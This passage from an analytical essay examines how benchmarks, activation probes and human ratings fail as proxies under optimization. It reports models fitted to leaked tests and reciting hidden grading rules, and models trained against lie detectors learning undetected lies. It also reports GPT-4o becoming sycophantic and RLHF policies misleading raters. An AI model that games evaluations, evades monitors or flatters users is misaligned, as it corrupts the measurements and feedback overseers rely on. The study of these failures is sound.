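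More recent gaps look smaller. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) estimate that state scores outpaced NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years between 2009 and 2024. Over ten years, that would add up to 0.25, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. They note that the two kinds of test may also measure different skills. In *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, Koretz and Hamilton (2003) warn that even real learning carries over only partly from one test to another, so comparing two trends is useful only when the disparity is very large. The Texas gap is probably large enough, but the recent national one is harder to interpret.

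### Reading the pattern across models

The table shows three invented models, with two possible sets of results on a rebuilt test.

| | Old test | New test, first case | New test, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Model B | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Model C | 86% | 76% | 84% |

In the first case, every model falls by 10 points. The new items are probably harder, since three developers are unlikely to have fitted their models to the old items by the same amount. In the second case, the new items can't be much harder, because B and C fall by only 2 points. A falls by 20, so about 18 points of its old score probably came from fitting to the old items. With 1,000 items in each test, a drop has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily explain a drop of 2 points but not 20.

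The coincidence is more likely if all three developers trained on the same leaked data. To check for this, a developer needs a control that can't have been fitted to the old items, such as a model whose training data are older than the test, or a group of people.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two of the most heavily used tests in machine learning, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both require a model to name what an image shows, choosing from ten categories in CIFAR-10 and a thousand in ImageNet. Researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the same images for almost a decade, which is a form of optimization pressure.

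Recht's group drew new images from the original sources and had people select them under the original instructions. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and a straight line described the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

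ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A drop in scores can come from chance, from fitting to the old images, or from a difference between the two sets of images. Chance could explain only about one point. To distinguish between the other two causes, Recht and colleagues looked at the slope of new scores against old scores. Later models had been through more rounds of selection on the old images. If that selection had inflated their scores, they would have improved less on the new images than on the old ones, and the slope would have been below 1. It was above 1 on both tests. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop was unlikely to come from years of reuse and that the new images were slightly harder, an ordinary distribution shift.

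Recht's group also showed how easily a test can become harder by accident. The people selecting images for ImageNet see a grid of candidates and pick those that belong to a category. The group made three test sets from the same pool of photographs. On average, 73% of the people who saw an image in the first set had picked it, compared with 85% in the second and 93% in the third. All three sets were correctly labelled, but average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the first set, 3.2 points lower for the second and 2.1 points higher for the third.

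This does not fully explain the drop. The original images had an average rate of 71%, so the 73% set should have been about as easy, yet that set produced the large drop. Each image's rate came from as few as ten people, so some harder images may have got into the new set because those people happened to pick them unusually often.

The slope is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a harder test lowers accuracy by more points for a weak classifier than for one close to 100%. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that accounts for this. It assigns each image a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and converts accuracy to a z-score, the point on a normal curve with that share of the area to its left. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, every classifier's z-score falls equally.

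That is close to what happened on CIFAR-10. Among the seven results listed in the main paper, the falls ranged from 12.5 points for the weakest classifier to 2.9 for the strongest, but all the z-scores fell by 0.42 to 0.47. On ImageNet, the z-scores of the eight listed classifiers fell by 0.31 to 0.36, with slightly larger falls for the better classifiers, so reuse may have had a small effect. Recht's group also acknowledge that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their method would not detect.

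By the same calculation, a harder test that lowers invented model A's score from 90% to 80% would lower another model's score from 60% to about 43%. The greater difficulty would explain both falls, even though a fall of 17 points would look suspicious beside A's 10.

### GSM1k

Five years later, a similar comparison for language models did find overfitting. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from human writers who used no language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Zhang's group then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

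They tested the match in several ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were if anything slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both. This is the right kind of control, although models that old are so weak at arithmetic that they could hardly have shown a difference.

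Accuracy fell by up to 8 points, but the drop varied by model family. Microsoft's Phi models and the Mistral models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size and release. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did better on the new problems. This resembles the second case in the table, so greater difficulty of the new problems does not explain the drops well.

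The models fitted to GSM8K could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of fitting. It seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test. If so, a small drop doesn't show that a model's training data excluded the test.

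To find out whether leaked items caused the drops, Zhang's group measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. The rank correlation between this probability and the drop was 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would make the link stronger.) Memorization therefore seems to explain some of the fitting, but several models did not follow the trend. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, one of the most heavily fitted, assigned the test a fairly low probability. Zhang's group suggest that its reward model may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models assigned the test a high probability but showed almost no drop.

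Developers can also fit a model to a test without leaking any of it, by training on very similar problems or by keeping the checkpoint that scores best on the test. Removing test items from the training data would not fix either problem.

### Newer comparisons

GSM8K is now so easy that it no longer separates leading models, and the ImageNet result predates modern language models. Newer attempts to rebuild tests mostly involve altering existing tasks, generating new ones or using only recent material.

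Lo and Lo made MaxxBench by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats a comparison of scores on the two benchmarks, in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the altered tasks and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the models may have been fitted to the original tasks, but the altered tasks may simply be harder. Drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points look more like the first case in the table, though 89 tasks are too few to tell the cases apart.

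Remembering the original task can also lower a model's score on an altered version. Schaeffer and Räuker found that a Kimi K3.1 model kept following a hidden grading rule from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, after the task had changed to contradict it. If a model does worse on the altered task than it would have without seeing the original, the drop in its score overstates how far the old score was inflated.

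Hidden test details in a model's output are more direct evidence of a leak than a lower score on a rebuilt test, because they don't depend on the two tests being equally difficult. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a four-part harmony but gives no vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro, when asked to list its instructions, included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. During ordinary attempts, the model stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3.

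The paper also tested base models, which have had only general pretraining, by letting them keep writing after they answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test problems with their answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. The paper corrects for this by counting every reproduced problem as wrong, which cuts ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%.

That correction is harsh, because ERNIE might have solved many of those problems anyway. The 17.2 points all come from the 19.9% of problems that it did not recite, so it got about 86% of those right, compared with 92% of the recited ones. If the unrecited problems are equally hard and unseen, the leak added only about 5 points to the score, but it added more if ERNIE had memorized many of them without reciting them. Testing ERNIE on a matched set of new problems would help settle how much the leak added.

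Other researchers avoid old items. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well base models predict newly published text, and notes that LiveBench and LiveCodeBench collect recently released questions and programming problems. A time-split test separates material from before and after a model's training data were collected. If scores fall at the same date for every model, the later items are probably harder. If each model's score falls at its own training cutoff, contamination is more likely.

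*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) instead generates new problems and asks models to guess a missing part of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much less often than on existing benchmarks. This is good evidence that the new problems had not leaked. It is weaker evidence that the old ones had, because their missing parts may have been easier to infer.

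### When a comparison with a new test is fair

A fresh-test comparison assumes that the two tests are equally difficult, or at least that any difference affects all the models predictably. Tests that people find equally hard may still differ in difficulty for models. In a small experiment by Recht and colleagues, the new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for the models were not noticeably harder for people.

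The old and new tests must also measure the same thing. If a new mathematics test has longer questions, models that read long texts badly will lose more points than the rest, and the uneven drops will look like fitting to the old test. NAEP has this problem when used to check state tests. GSM1k avoids most of it by closely copying how GSM8K was built.

Finally, the new test must not have leaked. Zhang's group kept GSM1k private, although they had to send the questions to companies whose models they could reach only online. They also promised to publish it by June 2025, so it may no longer be a fresh test for newer models. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large text collections, found that new benchmarks gradually turn up in recent web data. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark developers to hold back some items from the start, which would provide a matched test without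 having to rebuild one.

Even when all three assumptions hold, a matched test has the same flaws as the old one. If someone rebuilt SWE-bench Verified and again required function names that the descriptions never mention, models might score the same on both versions, and both scores would be too low. A stable score is evidence that models weren't fitted to the old items, but it isn't evidence that the benchmark ever measured its target.

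Equal scores on a rebuilt test do not rule out every kind of optimization pressure, as the parallel form in Koretz's district shows. If developers train models on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K, the models may do equally well on GSM1k and still struggle with arithmetic in a real invoice. Detecting that requires a test with a different design, and the change in design will itself cause some of the gap in scores.

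## Probes used as training signals

A probe scores a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text, whereas the proxies in the earlier cases score what a model writes or does. Developers use probes mainly for monitoring, but some researchers now use the scores to train models, which puts the probe under optimization pressure.

To fit a linear probe for lying, a developer collects answers labelled honest or dishonest, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer, often averaged over each answer. The probe gives an activation vector h the score

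z = w · h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts both until most dishonest answers score above zero and most honest ones score below it. In logistic regression, the usual method, a score of z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a score of 1.5 means an 82% chance of lying. The developer then measures the AUROC on labelled answers not used for fitting.

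### Reading a property or learning it

A high AUROC may reflect what the probe learned from its labels more than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this problem with part-of-speech probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained a second probe to predict those tags. Grammatical information in the model doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing which tag goes with each word.

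A linear probe and a small neural network identified real parts of speech about equally well, scoring 97.2% and 97.3%. On the control task, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Subtracting the control score leaves 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's accuracy is much weaker evidence that the model represents grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that predicting random tags is a rather trivial task, unlike natural language. For example, "love" would always get the same tag, although it can be a noun or a verb. Control tasks also can't show whether a probe for lying detects something that merely accompanies lies, such as an instruction to lie. A developer has to test the probe on other kinds of lie to find that out.

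### Unfamiliar lies

A common way to build a lie probe is to put the same factual statement after two prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other to be deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such a probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Nobody had trained the model against the probe, yet the probe's AUROC averaged only 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes fitted on part of a set and tested on the rest of it reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

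The 0.374 came from questions that pressured the model to lie about facts. In one example, it plays a Boeing spokesperson who is asked whether the company knew of software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. They raised the average to 0.797 by fitting the probe with different prompts, but they used the test results to choose the best prompts for each set. A single probe chosen on separate samples averaged 0.721.

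Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test detectors on lies with different motives and subjects. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai fitted probes on another dataset and tested them on four of the Liars' Bench sets. The logistic probes averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. They scored 0.84 when the model lied about things like being human, but only 0.13 when it falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Reversing the probes' scores would turn 0.13 into 0.87, but a developer would need labels for that kind of lie to know that the scores were backwards.

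Moustafa and colleagues also probed the activations that followed a question about whether the last answer was deceptive. Probes fitted on one dataset and tested on the other averaged 0.41, while probes fitted and tested on the same dataset averaged 0.93. The 0.93 probably overstates how well the probes detect lies, because a probe fitted within one dataset can use anything that separates its two classes, including the topic or wording of the prompt.

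*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that deception probes reached AUROCs of up to 1.000 on familiar data but at most 0.722 on two unfamiliar sets combined. In the training data, the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the instructions differed. The best probe reached 0.992 on the unfamiliar set built the same way, but no probe exceeded 0.706 on role-play, where the answers differ. A similar probe on a much larger model had scored 0.964 on role-play, so this weakness may shrink in larger models.

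Optimization caused none of these failures. The probes were valid for some kinds of lie and invalid from the start for others, even though the activations contained enough information to do better.

### Frozen and refitted probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen used probes as the only signal for making models less harmful or more honest. For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. At each step the model answered some prompts, a probe scored every token of the answers, and training adjusted the model to lower

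loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

The first term is a hinge loss on z, where a positive z marks a token as harmful or dishonest. A token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum being averaged, one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and one that scores −1 or below adds nothing. The KL term penalizes departures from the model as it was before this training, measured on a fixed set of ordinary requests. It helps to preserve general ability but does little to directly limit how answers to harmful requests change.

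In the frozen condition, the probe never changed. In the refitted condition, the researchers ran the original labelled texts through the updated model after every training step and continued fitting the probe on the new activations. Fitting a new probe each time instead gave broadly similar results.

With frozen probes, the hinge loss reached zero while harmfulness, which an automated judge scored from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell much further. The table gives results on 40 harmful requests not used to choose checkpoints. The fresh probe in the last column is a linear probe fitted from scratch after training.

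| Model | Training signal | Harmfulness | AUROC of a fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | One refitted probe | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 16 refitted probes | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Llama | None | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Llama | One frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Llama | One refitted probe | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Llama | 16 refitted probes | 0.05 | 0.87 |

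The set of 16 probes, which also used non-linear features, classified a token as harmful if any probe gave it a positive score. Before training, the set separated harmful from benign text about as well as the single probe did, so initial validity doesn't explain why the set trained the models better. Reward models with similar accuracy also differed in how well they trained a policy.

The frozen probe failed because training moved all the activations, harmful and benign, in the same direction. Suppose harmful answers score 2 on average and benign ones −2. If every score drops by 4, the averages become −2 and −6, and the probe no longer flags typical harmful answers. But the scores stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. A developer who tracked only the old probe's AUROC could therefore miss the failure, but would see it by checking how many known harmful answers the probe still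 flagged.

For honesty, the researchers used 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The share of answers that did not contradict those beliefs rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one refitted linear probe, to 0.70 with the 16 non-linear probes, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each checkpoint by its score on the same 100 questions. Picking the best of 24 equally honest checkpoints with independent errors would add about nine points. The actual inflation is likely to be smaller because neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so most of the rise to 0.75 should be real. However, the rise is measured against the untrained model, without the control that the frozen runs provide for harmfulness.

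### The refit test

When an old probe fails to detect a property, a developer can fit a new one on the model's current activations. If the new probe detects the property, the activations still contain the information and the old probe is at fault. The developer can then tell whether the old probe broke or never worked by checking how well it did on the same kind of data before training. The standard lie probe had never worked on many of Natarajan's datasets. The frozen harmfulness probe broke, because it had worked before the model was trained against it, and new probes still reached 0.85 to 0.90 afterward.

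Fresh probes did equally well after training with refitted probes, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. The test can't show whether behaviour improved, because the fresh probe's AUROC in the table is almost the same for models that remained harmful as for those that did not.

The test also needs labels that are still correct for the trained model. Training doesn't change whether a given text is harmful, but whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes. If training changes a belief, an answer labelled as a lie may become sincere, and a fresh probe fitted to the old labels would learn the wrong distinction.

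The Zurich and Tübingen researchers refitted their probes on fixed labelled texts, not on answers the trained model had written. Their results show that the model still processes harmful and benign text differently, but they are weaker evidence that a probe would catch the model's own harmful answers. The high AUROC for dishonesty also did not extend to every kind of lie. On MASK, a probe refitted after training reached only 0.69 to 0.72, but a probe had reached only 0.73 before training, so training had done little damage.

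A refit may fail because the model no longer represents the property, because it represents the property in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read, or because the developer has too few labelled examples. A more flexible probe might recover the property, but the developer would then need a control task to check that the new probe had not simply learned it from the labels.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) shows how hard a poor refit can be to interpret. Wehner and Fritz trained a small Gemma model to write less toxic replies, using either a text classifier or a probe to choose between candidates. A retrained probe reached an AUROC of only 0.770 on the classifier-trained model, even though no probe was used in its training, compared with 0.926 on the probe-trained model. The classifier-trained model wrote toxic replies only 11% of the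 time, so 500 samples would contain about 55 toxic examples. But the probe-trained model's rate was 14%, which would give about 70, so a shortage of toxic examples probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once, so the difference may partly be chance.

### What the lower harmfulness scores measured

The harmfulness score is also a proxy. After training with refitted probes, the chosen models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. More often they changed the subject to something benign, such as answering a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish". A large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text, such as one repeated sentence or a list of numbers with no text beside them. These answers are all harmless, so they lower the score, but they would not satisfy a developer who wanted clear refusals.

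Sorting the answers into categories revealed the problem. Standard tests of general ability would have missed it, because scores stayed close to their original level. Refitting the probe on the original texts probably couldn't have prevented the problem, because those texts contain no labelled examples of disrupted answers.

The honesty experiment did not have this problem, and the answers stayed coherent. But MASK checks whether an answer contradicts the model's belief, so an answer can pass and still contain other errors. One trained model, under pressure to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, insisted that it did, but falsely added that the first skeleton was initially mislabelled as *Diplodocus*.

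The reduction in harmfulness was also fragile. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 refitted probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its ordinary safety training, stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest that further training may override the small update made by training with probes. A developer would therefore need to repeat the behavioural test after any later fine-tuning, even if the probe still worked.

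### When training on a probe changes behaviour

Training through a frozen probe also had little effect in Wehner and Fritz's other experiment. They fine-tuned the Gemma model on toxic comments and added a penalty based on a probe's score. The toxicity rate rose from 0.22 to 0.38 without the penalty and to 0.35 with it. That is a difference of three replies in the 100 they tested, which could easily be chance.

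The penalty let training change the activations that the probe scored. When Wehner and Fritz used the probe only to choose between replies that the untrained model had written, toxicity fell from 0.23 to 0.14. With the text classifier, it fell to 0.11. In this version, the probe scored the replies before training began, so training could not change the activations it used.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of protection in reinforcement learning. They trained Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own false claims, and rewarded it using probes that read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Ten percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, and the rest came from its retractions and corrections, including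 their effect on what it wrote next.

Much of the reduction did not require the training, since the untrained model achieved roughly 31% with the same monitoring and with corrections inserted as it wrote. Prasad and colleagues also checked that the trained model had not just become more cautious, and found that it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. The reward probes selected corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the labels for fitting the probes and the final judgements, so a consistent error in its output could affect both.

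Freezing the activations does not protect a weak detector, as Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found. They simulated raters who like lies they don't notice. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They used these rewards to generate preference labels and trained Llama models on the results. If the detector caught every lie with the same probability p, the average reward for lying would be

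2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

This is less than the reward for the truth whenever p is above one third. Yet when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the dataset, reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. The models had learned to tell lies that the detector missed, so its catch rate on the original data no longer applied.

Refitting the probe on the original labelled texts would not have helped here. The detector read the original model's activations, so the same texts would have given the same activations and the same probe. Finding the fault would have required new labels on the trained model's answers, much as fixing a reward model requires new comparisons. A probe can break because training changes the activations it reads or because the model starts producing outputs that the probe misjudges, and refitting on old texts can repair only the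 first of these faults.

Three changes made honest models more likely. Training against a detector that caught over 90% of lies usually produced an honest model. With a detector that caught about 70%, a strong KL penalty, which kept the policy close to an honest reference model, also usually produced one. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic catch rates. Cundy and Gleave suggest this is because DPO gives the model no chance to try different lies and see which are rewarded.

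These studies all used fairly small models and different target behaviours, so they don't establish a general threshold for a safe probe. They do suggest that penalizing a model through a single frozen probe works poorly, and that using an accurate probe on activations the training can't change works considerably better.

### Should developers train on internals?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the tools they use to see how it produced that output, because such training teaches the model to defeat tools they need to catch misbehaviour. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which defends such training only under certain conditions, quotes an earlier version of this objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of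 bad thoughts partly favours "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect".

The dispute revived in 2026 over Goodfire, the company where Prasad's group works. Goodfire plans to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defended this kind of research. Nanda does not know whether using it on the most advanced models would be a net benefit, but thinks it could help safety a great deal and that not finding out would be a mistake. Nanda also sees little immediate risk, because the method would be very awkward to fit into how leading companies currently train models.

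The frozen-probe results support Mowshowitz's warning about any single tool. The refit results count against the stronger claim that training on internals must destroy a developer's ability to monitor the model, and the Zurich and Tübingen researchers present them that way. But they trained for at most 50 steps and studied properties that people could label. Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, and nobody has these for the deception that most worries Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky, because nobody has caught it.

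Repeated training against a probe may make the remaining bad behaviour steadily harder to find, because each round removes some of what the probe detects and leaves what it misses. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some probes out of training. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, held-out probes still reached an AUROC of 0.938 after a different probe had chosen the training examples. However, held-out probes fitted on the same kind of labels may miss the same cases as the training probe, so their agreement with it is not fully independent evidence.

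## Human ratings

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A small group of users had tried the update before release and liked it. Human ratings often serve as the gold labels for other proxies, so a fault in the ratings can go undetected by every check that relies on them.

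### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier of two post-mortems, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

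The new model generally did well in offline tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and in an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of its users with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

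The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings. Its other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, also reflect what users like. If users like flattery, a model trained to please them will do well on all three.

OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which fits a proxy that was invalid from the start, because it suggests that the ratings were biased before anyone trained on them. But OpenAI also found the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Such ratings could separate failures from acceptable answers and still reward flattery once training had removed most of the failures. A change in how people used ChatGPT may also have contributed. OpenAI says that people were using it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and a thumbs-up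 for working code is probably better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up for advice about a marriage.

Most likely, the ratings were somewhat biased from the start and training on them made the bias matter much more. Neither post-mortem reports the data needed to check this, but OpenAI could have experts grade a sample of the old model's answers without seeing the users' ratings. If flattering answers got more thumbs-up than equally good answers that didn't flatter, the bias was already there. Grading the updated model's answers the same way would show whether the ratings had become less informative. OpenAI would also need a training run with every change except the thumbs signal, since the changes to memory could have caused some of the sycophancy.

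*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by undermining the user's own judgement, got a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. The ratings came from ordinary use, so this looks like a problem of initial validity, although the data include only people who chose to click.

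### Errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They instructed several language models to write cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark answers that contained factual errors. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
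|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers judged the assertive answers to be the most accurate, while the researchers found the most errors in them. The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each tone, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers on assertive answers is much too large to be chance, but the researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

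Asking crowdworkers about one kind of error at a time did not ensure that they judged only that error. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. The instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt, but the crowdworkers still marked these answers as less factual, probably because the answers seemed bad overall. When other crowdworkers gave a single score for quality, refusals lowered the score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

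These are faults of initial validity, because the researchers changed the tone with an instruction and did not optimize anything for the ratings. But assertiveness correlated with the quality scores at 0.68, so training on such scores would probably make a model more assertive whether or not it became more accurate.

### The same raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of optimization directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (This is a different Wen from the one who studied reward-model accuracy.) The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they didn't know whether the model had been through RLHF.

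For the reading task, Wen's group trained one policy on a reward model built from human judgements of similar answers, and another on a general one built from public votes on chatbots. For programming, the policy was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests. Real accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval went up. The last two columns give the figures before and after training.

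| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements by raters | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Suppose a developer knew only that raters approved 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. If these raters approve about half of all wrong programs, whoever wrote them, they were unsuitable from the start and the developer needs better ones. But if they caught most wrong programs before training, and training produced errors that they miss, the developer could still use them for ordinary outputs, though not for this model's. Only the raters' error rate before training can distinguish the two cases.

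By that test, the programming raters were fairly good at first and became much worse. The reading raters were poor throughout. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, and they were wrong more than 40% of the time before any RLHF. After the model was trained on the specific reward model, they did worse than chance. The reading ratings were therefore a poor proxy from the start and also broke under optimization.

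Any training might make a model's arguments more fluent and therefore more convincing, so the comparison also needs a control. Wen's group trained additional policies on true correctness. These became more accurate, raters' approval of them rose only slightly or fell, and they misled raters much less than the policies trained on the imperfect rewards did. Lack of effort by the raters doesn't explain the results either, since they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the original's.

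The design is better established than the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that much of the evidence may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the three experiments and found no support for the original claim, but did not rerun the other two. If a bug keeps a policy from learning to answer correctly, persuasion may be the only way to raise its reward, so the effect could be real in the buggy experiment but rare in ordinary training. The figures in the table are best read as an example of how to diagnose the fault, not as an estimate of how often RLHF causes it.

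### Preferences for agreement

Newer studies mostly examine flattery. A good assistant should agree with a user who is right, so their results depend on whether people prefer agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore classified each user's claim by validity before checking which replies people had preferred. They applied an AI grader to three collections of human preferences and calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

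This gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset labelled by crowdworkers. It was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries. In many cases, raters preferred replies that agreed with a valid claim. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the same kind of rating can be biased in one dataset and nearly unbiased in another.

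The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test examples, but that test used a simpler yes-or-no question than the one used to measure the gaps. If the grader's mistakes mostly go in one direction, they could easily account for a gap of 1.5 points. The gaps were in the same direction with two other graders.

Even a modest gap can have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable reply won 35.5% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, with the rest tied, so its odds of winning were 1.43 to 1. A standard reward model turns the logarithm of these odds into a difference in reward. If training maximizes reward minus b times the KL divergence, and the replies differ in nothing else, then

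odds of agreeing after training = odds before × 1.43^(1/b)

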